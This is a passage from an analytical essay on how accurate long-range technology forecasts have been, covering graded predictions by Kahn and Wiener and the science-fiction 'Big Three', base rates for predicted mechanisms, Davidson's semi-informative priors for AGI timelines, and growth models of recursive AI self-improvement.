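Enthusiasts' accuracy is easier to measure because some of them published long lists of predictions. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for Open Philanthropy, evaluated one of the best-known lists, from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The list names 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

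In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to independently grade a set of technology forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 5 meant the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard. The best included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation, inexpensive missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

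Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser interpreted it using a second list of 25 innovations, which they called less likely and described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought each item on the main list was more than 83 percent likely, and expected at least 83 successes. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, more so than untrained people usually are when answering general knowledge questions.

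He is more cautious about whether 45 percent is a bad score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is nothing to compare it with, and many of the items were vague. The figure also combines different kinds of mistake. Long human hibernation failed because nobody found a way to do it. An American test in 1962 had already shown that nuclear explosives could dig, leaving a crater almost 400 metres wide, but the fallout made the method unattractive. An item that all eight judges graded "Not Yet" counted as inaccurate even if Kahn and Wiener had been wrong only about the date.

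Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) describes a larger test. To find out whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved any attention, he commissioned the research company Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, so their fame came from their stories rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. Arb used only their non-fiction. It collected 475 files, covering about a third of that work, and graded each prediction it found as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous ones, and the last column counts them as wrong.

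| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports figures for the technical predictions, and subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for the others.

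| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on technology itself. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected more and more ground traffic to travel a foot or two above the surface. He was right that machines could do this, since hovercraft already existed, but people didn't choose to travel that way.

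These scores are poor evidence about dates. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 of the predictions scored right or wrong were difficult, technical and clearly dated. Asimov got 5 of 6 right, Clarke got 6 of 11, and Heinlein missed his only one. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Clarke's misses include a 1949 forecast that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983.

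Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky sees hit rates of 40 to 50 percent in several such studies, including the study of Kahn and Wiener's predictions. He concludes that people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, but often state them with too much confidence. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gives Arb's own verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

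### Why the graders disagree

Other graders are much harsher. Spicer notes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that such scores are disputed and points to the programmer Dan Luu, who graded futurists from a Wikipedia list. Luu counted predictions as correct only if they had come true as written. By that standard, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business author Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu could not grade several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

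Part of the difference comes from who was on the list. Kurzweil mostly extended exponential trends. In 2001 he expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within ten years, when in the United States it was rising by about 0.2 years annually. A failed trend forecast like this is weak evidence about predicted mechanisms.

Scores also depend on the grading rules. Counting near misses as misses lowers Asimov's score from 44 to 35 percent. A strict grader also excludes statements that could not have been wrong. Arb marked as correct a remark that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the full, but "may well" allows for either outcome.

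The same marks can give different results depending on how they are combined. In 2020, volunteers judged 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. If all the votes are pooled, 12 percent are for "true". If the marks for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true". Averaging is the better method here because the volunteers skipped different questions, so some predictions got more votes than others. Karnofsky used the pooled votes, but they also show that Kurzweil did badly, with 52 percent for plain "false". An earlier assessment of his predictions about 2009, only ten years ahead, had found about as many true as false.

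Spicer tested how much marks depend on the grader by giving an AI model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and nearly the same marking scheme as Arb's. Of the ten predictions that both the model and Arb's graders marked, seven got the same mark. The model was generally harsher. It also found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article on different runs, so the number of predictions in a text is partly a matter of judgement too.

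Comparing Clarke's 47 percent with Kurzweil's 7 percent therefore makes little sense. Comparisons within one study are more informative, because the same people applied the same rules. In Arb's data, technical predictions still score higher than social ones when all the ambiguous predictions count as misses. Asimov then scores 48 percent on technology and 28 percent on its interaction with the economy and culture. Clarke scores 43 and 34 percent, and Heinlein 35 and 19.

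### Better at feasibility than at dates or consequences

Muehlhauser had already formed a similar impression from reading old predictions and histories of invention. In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), he writes that educated elites almost always greatly underestimate what will become feasible. He thinks futurists judge feasibility far better, as long as they respect known physics, but often expect technologies too early. He also thinks they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which working prototypes will make commercial sense.

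He describes these as impressions and says that a systematic survey would be expensive. His method may also make the futurists look more accurate than they were. When a technology's feasibility is still unsettled, he looks at whether informed opinion has moved towards it. He counts machine intelligence in favour of early believers such as Alan Turing, because many more people took it seriously by 1980 than in 1955. This is a reasonable rough guide, but opinion can also move towards an idea that later fails. Early reports from ZETA persuaded many people that fusion had been achieved in hot plasma, but the claim lasted only a few months.

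A commenter disagreed with Muehlhauser, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* for the view that most technological predictions are wrong, whoever makes them. The commenter's main example was the airship, which was proposed in the late seventeenth century, flown as a prototype in the mid-nineteenth and mass-produced just before the First World War. Its proponents were wrong about nearly all its uses. Airships could not capture cities or sink navies, and they were expensive and dangerous for passengers. The example seems to support Muehlhauser more than it contradicts him, since the proponents were right that airships could fly and wrong about the consequences.

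Another commenter thought that failing to predict an invention, such as home computers or the web, was worse than predicting too much. Hit rates leave out such failures. Someone replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 short story, "A Logic Named Joe". But magazines published so much science fiction that a reader can find a story to match almost any invention, much as the Royal Society found modern equivalents for Boyle's wishes.

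Whether a predicted date is too early or too late seems to depend partly on who makes the prediction. Bhabha and later fusion planners expected useful fusion power too early, and Drexler expected assemblers too early. Wright and the *New York Times* expected flight too late. But a reader can't simply assume that promoters predict too early and sceptics too late, because Wright was an inventor and was still pessimistic about flight.

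### How long possible inventions waited

A technology can arrive late because something necessary is missing, or because everything is available but nobody has yet put it together. The engineer Brian Potter tried to measure the second kind of delay in a 2026 study for his newsletter, Construction Physics. He used an AI model to estimate when each of 190 inventions first became possible, and obtained dates for 166. About 90 percent of these, including all 60 made after 1900, appeared within 50 years of the date when, by the model's estimate, they became "straightforward" to make.

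If those 60 are among the 166, all the inventions that waited more than half a century are among the 106 older ones, and they make up about one in six of that group. The modern record is better, but 60 cases are too few to show that long waits no longer happen. Even if 5 percent of modern inventions waited that long, a sample of 60 would contain none about one time in twenty.

The dates are also judgements made in hindsight. An AI model's training data probably included when each invention appeared and why historians think it appeared then, which may pull the model's estimates towards the real date and make the delays look shorter. It is also easier to call something "straightforward" once it exists. A century before the first powered aeroplane flew, Cayley thought that building one needed only skilled craftsmen.

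A list of inventions contains no failures, so the study cannot show how often described mechanisms turn out to work. The list also leaves out anything that has been possible for decades but that nobody has made. If a device became straightforward to build in 1950 and is first built in 2040, its delay is 90 years, but a list drawn up in 2026 cannot include it. Modern delays are therefore probably longer than the 60 cases suggest.

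Even so, Potter's work helps to explain why people who had the right mechanism so often got the date wrong. The aeroplane took 104 years from Cayley's silver disc to the Flyer, but Potter estimates that engines made it possible only from the late 1880s, almost 90 years after the disc and about 15 before the Flyer. Lilienfeld's transistor took 35 years, most of which passed before anyone found out how to stop the semiconductor's surface from trapping electrons. Neither Cayley nor Lilienfeld knew how long the missing part would take, and Potter counts his 50 years only from when every part is available.

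## What base rates the cases support

The fourteen mechanisms covered so far give a rough base rate for ideas of this kind. Nobody has published them as a sample, so the selection, scores and calculations are only illustrative. Each delay ends when someone first demonstrated the process or ruled it out, and practical use usually came later.

| Mechanism | Year described | Natural example known at the time | Score in December 2026 | Delay in years |
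|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799 | Birds | Realized in practice | 104 |
| Rocket to orbit | 1903 | None | Realized in practice | 54 |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | None | Realized in practice | 35 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1934 | None (Oklo came to light in 1972) | Realized in practice | 8 |
| Cloning of an adult mammal | 1938 | Partial: identical twins | Realized in practice | 58 |
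| Laser | 1958 | None | Realized in practice | 2 |
| Fusion power | 1946 | Partial: the Sun | Shown physically but not yet practical | 76 |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer | 1985 | None | Shown physically but not yet practical | About 40 |
| Space elevator | 1960 | None | Open | 66 so far |
| Molecular assembler | 1981 | Partial: the ribosome | Open | 45 so far |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1942 | None | Ruled out | 4 |
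| Net power from muon-catalysed fusion | 1947 | None | Ruled out with present muon sources | About 40 |
| Interstellar ramjet | 1960 | Partial: the stars | Ruled out as first described | 18 |
| Energy from hafnium, triggered by X-rays | 1999 | None | Ruled out at the claimed rate | 2 |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, the delay for fusion ends with the 2022 laser shot, although a Los Alamos machine had produced a little fusion in hot plasma by 1958.

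### How often the mechanisms worked

Researchers have made eight of the fourteen processes work and ruled out four, while two remain open. The success rate among the twelve resolved cases is 67 percent.

A common correction for small samples is *Laplace's rule of succession*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that s successes in n cases give an estimate of

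**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

Here the rule gives 9/14, or 64 percent. It assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. On the same assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 43 and 83 percent. Even this wide range accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these cases are not a random sample.

Practical success is less common. Six of the fourteen mechanisms (43 percent) do their intended job at a price someone pays. Laplace's rule of succession gives 7/16, or 44 percent.

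Leaving out the open cases probably makes the physical success rate too high, because failures are harder to confirm than successes. The rate falls to 8 out of 14, or 57 percent, if the assembler and the space elevator both fail, and rises to 71 percent if both succeed. The practical rate is too low if fusion, quantum computers or either open case eventually becomes practical.

The practical rate also depends on when someone calculates it. By 1950 people had described eight of the fourteen mechanisms. Only flight and the chain reaction, which already powered atomic bombs, were in practical use, so the rate would have been one in four. Five of the eight were open at the time, and four of those have since worked. But the table would not include a mechanism that was open in 1950 and was later forgotten, so these cases are not evidence that four-fifths of open cases succeed.

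The delays suggest that some failures are missing from these cases. The four ruled-out mechanisms took 2, 4, 18 and about 40 years to refute, a median of 11, whereas the eight that worked took a median of 47. This gap probably arises because a mechanism is scored "ruled out" only if somebody cares enough to test it and the test is fairly easy, which leaves out the slow failures, rather than because failure is really quicker to establish.

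Changing a single score moves the result by several percentage points. Ignition of the atmosphere is unusual on this list because nobody wanted it to work. Without it, the physical rate is 8 out of 11, and Laplace's rule gives 69 percent. If muon-catalysed fusion were also counted as open, because someone may find a way to make muons using less energy, the estimate would be 9/12, or 75 percent.

Having a natural example made little difference in this sample. Among the resolved cases, three of the four mechanisms with at least a partial natural example worked, compared with five of the eight without one. If one of those three had failed, the group without natural examples would have had the higher success rate.

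### Allowing for forgotten failures

These rates are not adjusted for selection bias. Suppose a mechanism that works is five times as likely to end up on a list like this as one that fails. Eight successes and four failures give odds of 2 to 1. Dividing by five gives true odds of 0.4 to 1, or a success rate of 29 percent (0.4/1.4).

| How many times likelier a success is to be remembered | Physical success rate | Practical success rate |
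|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 67% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 29% | 13% |
| 10 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 9% | 4% |

The last column starts from odds of 6 to 8, for the six practical mechanisms against the other eight. This correction is the rougher of the two because fusion and quantum computing are famous but not practical.

Nobody has measured the factor, and the answer depends on it more than on any of the scores. Kahn and Wiener's list provides a weak clue, because they wrote it without knowing which innovations would succeed, and it scored 45 percent. If that were also the true rate for predicted mechanisms, the factor would be about 2.4. It could be larger, because many items on the list were easier than anything in the table, or smaller, because items that arrived after 2000 counted as misses. The ten less famous cases were also deliberately chosen to include both successes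 and failures, so their proportions partly reflect that choice. A physical success rate anywhere from 20 to 60 percent seems defensible.

It would be better to choose cases without considering how they turned out. *Overview*, the guide to the dataset that includes Snodin and Kinniment's summaries, describes a list of ten technologies picked for being important and ambitious, including fusion reactors, quantum computing, atomically precise manufacturing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries and meat grown from cells. RNA vaccines are now in wide use, but most of the others are still in laboratories or small-scale production, and nobody has shown any of them to be impossible. A list like this avoids some hindsight, but too few of its technologies have clearly succeeded or failed to give a success rate. Even a sensible selection rule can also bias the sample, since the compilers collected data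 on reusable spaceflight, a clear success, but left it out because most of the work had happened outside universities.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, suggests collecting predictions from around 1850 to 1920 that seemed highly ambitious or crazy at the time and counting how many came true. Drawing the predictions from complete archives instead of histories of invention would avoid most of the problems with the table above.

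### From whether to when

We can't infer from a success rate how long success will take. Davidson's report was mainly about the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort people are putting into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to this person.

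If each year counts as a trial, then after 64 years without AGI, up to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and 91 percent within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With one-month trials, the ten-year chance in 1956 becomes 99 percent.

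Davidson's alternative starts from a *first-trial probability* of 1/N, the chance of success in the first year of effort. The forecaster begins as if she had already seen N imaginary trials, including one success, which he calls a *virtual success*. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2.

To find the chance of success over the next m years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

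(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of success is one minus this, or

**m / (N − 1 + n + m)**

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300. With 64 failures behind and 16 years to go, the formula gives

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2 percent.

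| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |

Past failures matter less than people might expect. Someone who started with a 1/300 yearly chance of success never expected it quickly, so 64 years without success only reduce that chance to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the length of the search alone cannot justify a forecaster's belief that AGI by 2036 is very unlikely. The forecaster must have expected AGI to take centuries from the beginning, or have other evidence.

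The number of virtual successes measures the forecaster's initial confidence. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 1/100 and sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, because she starts as if she had already seen 1,000 trials. Davidson thought the second change was too small for someone who had no closely similar projects to learn from.

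### Where 1/300 came from

Davidson took the first-trial probability from several reference classes. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and listed eleven examples of major progress, with a median completion time of 75 years. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives a mean of 78 years. The examples include particle physics, from 1895 to the completion of the theory in 1970; antibiotics, from 1900 to 1962; and steam engines, from the first commercial model in 1712 to 1860, when they supplied 80 percent of power in the United States.

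Times of this length suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement then lowers the estimate to 1/300, partly because AGI may be unusually hard and partly because all the examples are successes. For this selection bias, it reduces the estimate by a factor of three. That factor is a judgement, like the factor of five in the calculation above, but it applies to the yearly chance of success rather than to the share of ideas that ever work.

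The 75-year median also measures something different from the delays in the table of fourteen mechanisms. The supplement counts aviation from 1900, before any controlled powered flight, to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969. Those 69 years leave out the century after Cayley's design and include 66 years of improvement after the Wrights succeeded. Different start and end points could easily have given a median of 40 or 120 years.

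The delays in the table happen to give a similar answer. The median for the eight mechanisms that worked is 47 years. Adding the assembler and the space elevator raises it to between 50 and 56, depending on when, if ever, an assembler arrives. In Davidson's formula, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after N − 1 years, so these delays correspond to an N of about 55. The formula then predicts success within 20 years in 27 percent of cases and within 50 years in 48 percent. Of the ten mechanisms, two succeeded within 20 years and four within 50. The fit is reasonable for such a simple formula, but the ten exclude every mechanism known to have failed, so 1/55 is too optimistic for a new idea.

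Davidson's other reference classes gave figures in the same broad range. If only two past technologies changed work and society as much as AGI would, the yearly chance of another should be below about 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he found this comparison the least informative. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak, and that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

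Davidson also counted trials in other ways. If each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research counts as a trial, a fast-growing field has more trials per year, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent. Defining trials by the computing power of the largest AI systems instead raises it to 15 percent. Davidson averaged these methods, with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a final estimate of 8 percent by 2036, within a range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

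The forecast depends so heavily on the first-trial probability that a small slip can change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a generally clear explanation of the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent. His first-trial probability was a third of one percent, and 4 percent was his forecast for 2036 with yearly trials. Starting from 4 percent would have raised that forecast to 15 percent.

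### Objections to the method

In the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the plain version of Laplace's rule. He pointed out that the scientists who founded the field in 1956 were very optimistic, so a high first-trial probability may not have seemed absurd to them. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. People know that AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal partly because 65 years of work have not achieved it. If a forecaster lowers the first-trial probability for that reason and then lowers the estimate again for the 65 years, the result is too low.

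Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 anyway, because it would let people automate nearly all work. But he accepted that hindsight might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative. He had a stronger argument against the plain rule. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace. Since the rule expected success almost at once, 64 years of failure would leave her more than 90 percent sure in 2020 that AGI was impossible, and she would give it less than a 2 percent chance by 2036. If she had started from the less optimistic 1/100, she would instead give it 6.3 percent.

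A more basic objection is that the chance of success is not the same every year. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1810, because no engine was light enough. If someone in 1880 had applied the formula to flight, counting from Cayley's disc with an N of 300, it would have given a 23/(299 + 81 + 23), or 5.7 percent, chance of success by 1903. By Potter's estimate, engines were good enough within a decade, and the real chance had become much higher. The formula would not have reflected this change because it uses no information about engines.

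Davidson acknowledged that a constant chance is unrealistic and tested models in which several separate problems all have to be solved. These give a much lower chance in the first decades and a higher one later. When he adjusted them to have the same chance of success over the first 100 years, the 4.2 percent forecast rose to 5.4 percent with two problems and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The closeness of these forecasts offers limited reassurance, because the models also assume that the forecaster does not know how many problems remain, and in most of the fourteen cases somebody did. The Wrights knew by 1902 that they had lift and control, and the builders of Chicago Pile-1 could watch the neutron count rise.

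### The forecasts five years later

No AI system yet meets Davidson's definition of AGI, so the isolated forecaster must count nearly six more years of failure. With n at 70 and ten years left, the simple formula now gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6 percent, of AGI by 2036. Davidson calculated in advance that if nobody built AGI by the end of 2025, his overall estimate should fall from 8 to 4.6 percent.

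Anyone who has followed AI since 2021 has good reason to move in the other direction. In 2026 alone, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures, so even the rate of 1 in 170 a year, which came from human mathematicians, is out of date. Davidson meant his calculation as a starting point and deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, so these results don't show that it was wrong. But that evidence is now so extensive that the starting point should have little influence on a forecast about AGI. The method is more useful for technologies where the only new evidence each year is that nobody has succeeded.

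### How suddenly progress comes

Once a mechanism works, performance may rise gradually or jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity has been rising by two units a year and a new machine beats a five-year-old record by 200 units, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

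Three of the fourteen mechanisms appear in the data, and the results depend on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. Records for aircraft speed between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump by a British jet in 1956. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a 351-year jump in how fast an army could send a weapon over the ocean. Aeroplanes had improved steadily, but until then ships had been the fastest way to make that crossing. The R-7, the Soviet missile that also launched Sputnik, added another jump of about 500 years in 1957.

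Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier pattern and equaled a century or more of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats this share as a loose upper limit. The strength of chess programs had no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

Sempere tried to get a less biased figure by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had probably seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that a third of these 12 would pass a stricter test like that of AI Impacts, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. His guess of a third may be slightly low, because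 AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies he thought might have made big jumps and confirmed three.

Sempere also counted how many years each technology with a big jump took to reach it, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, excluding printing, which jumped in the fifteenth century. From this he estimated a chance of roughly 1 percent a year for a technology that will jump at some point, or 0.1 percent a year for one about which nothing else is known. These estimates assume that a jump is equally likely every year, a weakness they share with Davidson's formula.

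## Recursive self-improvement as a predicted mechanism

In a 1959 lecture, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, predicted that people would one day build a machine good enough to design a better one. That machine could design a better one still, and Good expected an "explosion" to follow. He guessed that the first machine might cost $100 million.

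Good gave a fuller argument in 1965. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but no one did.

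"Unquestionably" was also too strong. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine that took a year to design may need two years to design its own successor. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had been more careful in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reproduces passages in which he argued that machines below some "critical size" can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process "can become explosive", though he could not say what that size was.

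In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In Chicago Pile-1, each fission led to 1.0006 further fissions on average, just above the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining reaction. He argued that an AI whose self-improvements each led to 1.0006 further improvements on average would likewise differ greatly from one whose improvements each led to 0.9994. If he is right, slow progress below the threshold is poor evidence about the speed of progress above it. The comparison doesn't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

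### Assistance, automation and acceleration

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three claims. *Assistance* means AI makes AI research faster. *Automation* means AI systems do nearly all of the research, including deciding what to try. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means progress then keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more people or chips. Good predicted self-sustaining acceleration, which neither assistance nor automation guarantees.

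Conitzer ran into this ambiguity in October 2026 at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to pursue recursive self-improvement. The members first had to ask whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps, or only when AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve each stage. They also disagreed about what would happen next. One possibility Conitzer lists is that the process "fizzles out" after producing somewhat better AI.

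### When each improvement speeds up the next

A simple growth model shows what self-sustaining acceleration requires. *Software efficiency* is the performance AI software gets from a given amount of computing power. It doubles when, for example, a new training method gets the same results with half the computing power.

The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency therefore requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because it multiplies a larger total by the same factor. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find.

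Once AI does all the research, better software also increases the effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If they lose nothing by working in parallel, effort accumulates twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the last, is then

**2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

When r is 1.4, this is 2^(−0.29), or 0.82, so each doubling takes 18 percent less time than the one before. When r is 0.7, it is 2^0.43, or 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer.

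| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.4, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 5.6 years, which is impossible because every program needs some computation to do useful work. The formula therefore implies that progress would speed up until software got close enough to its limits for r to fall below 1.

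The comparison with a chain reaction is imperfect below the threshold. The reaction in a pile with a k of 0.99 dies out without an outside source of neutrons, whereas AI systems with an r of 0.7 would keep improving their software indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r well for the kind of AI that matters here. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated it for older kinds of software with longer records. Their estimates were about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, on opposite sides of the threshold.

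In 2025 Tom Davidson, by then at the research group Forethought, and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for r across AI software as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They allowed for r to fall as software approaches its limits. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

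Much of the uncertainty about r comes from how to count research effort. Suppose software efficiency doubled seven times while cumulative researcher-years doubled five times. Then r is 7/5, or 1.4. But researchers also ran far more experiments over that period. If a better measure of effort, one that includes experiments, doubled ten times, then r is 7/10, or 0.7.

### Do experiments need more chips?

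The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Kwa (2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives computing nearly half the weight:

**speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

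Research labour and chips are both measured as multiples of their starting values. With the chips fixed, ten times as much labour makes research only 3.5 times faster, and a tenfold speedup takes 66 times the labour.

In the growth model, a doubling of software efficiency now makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, instead of twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if 0.55 × r, which has the same role as k, is above 1. That requires an r of more than 1.8. At an r of 1.4 the product is 0.77, and software that seemed to be heading for an explosion would improve more slowly with each doubling.

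Some economists expect a harder limit. In Greenblatt's formula enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips, but labour and computing may be more like left and right shoes. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour cannot speed up research by more than

**(1/0.45)^(σ/(1 − σ))**

if computing starts with a 45 percent share. This ceiling is 2.2 times at a σ of 0.5, 6.4 times at 0.7 and 24 times at 0.8. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Someone who is sure that computing is a bottleneck therefore still has to say how tight a bottleneck it is.

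Defenders of the explosion reply that researchers can get more from the same chips. AI researchers could choose experiments better, make fewer mistakes in setting them up and stop the hopeless ones early. Better software also lets the same experiment run on less computing. If every doubling of software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, effective computing would double along with labour, and the threshold would return to r = 1. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Testing an idea on the largest model of the day doesn't take less computing as software improves, because the largest model keeps getting larger.

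In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily labour and computing can replace each other in AI research, and two reasonable methods gave opposite answers. When they counted all research computing alike, labour and computing replaced each other easily. When they adjusted for the growing size of the largest experiments, adding more of one helped little without more of the other.

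### AI already speeds up AI research

Early evidence for assistance was surprisingly poor. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomized trial with experienced programmers. The programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them about 20 percent slower. METR started a larger experiment that August, but METR (2026) reported that its results were unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools useful, but the earlier trial suggests that their own estimates of the effect may be wrong.

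Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that under the standard economic model this would multiply each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and none of their other work got faster. Kwa stresses that some colleagues disagree.

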